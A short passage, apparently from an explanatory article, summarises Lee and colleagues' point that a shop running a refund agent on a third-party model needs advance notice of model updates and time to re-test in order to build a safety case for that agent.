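Lee and colleagues also note that many organisations build their products on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice. The shop with the refund agent knows what the agent is allowed to do but cannot examine the model or stop its developer from retraining it. The developer can test each new version but may not know that the shop has given it access to refunds. A safety case for the agent needs both kinds of information, so the shop would need advance notice of each new version and enough time to repeat its own tests.
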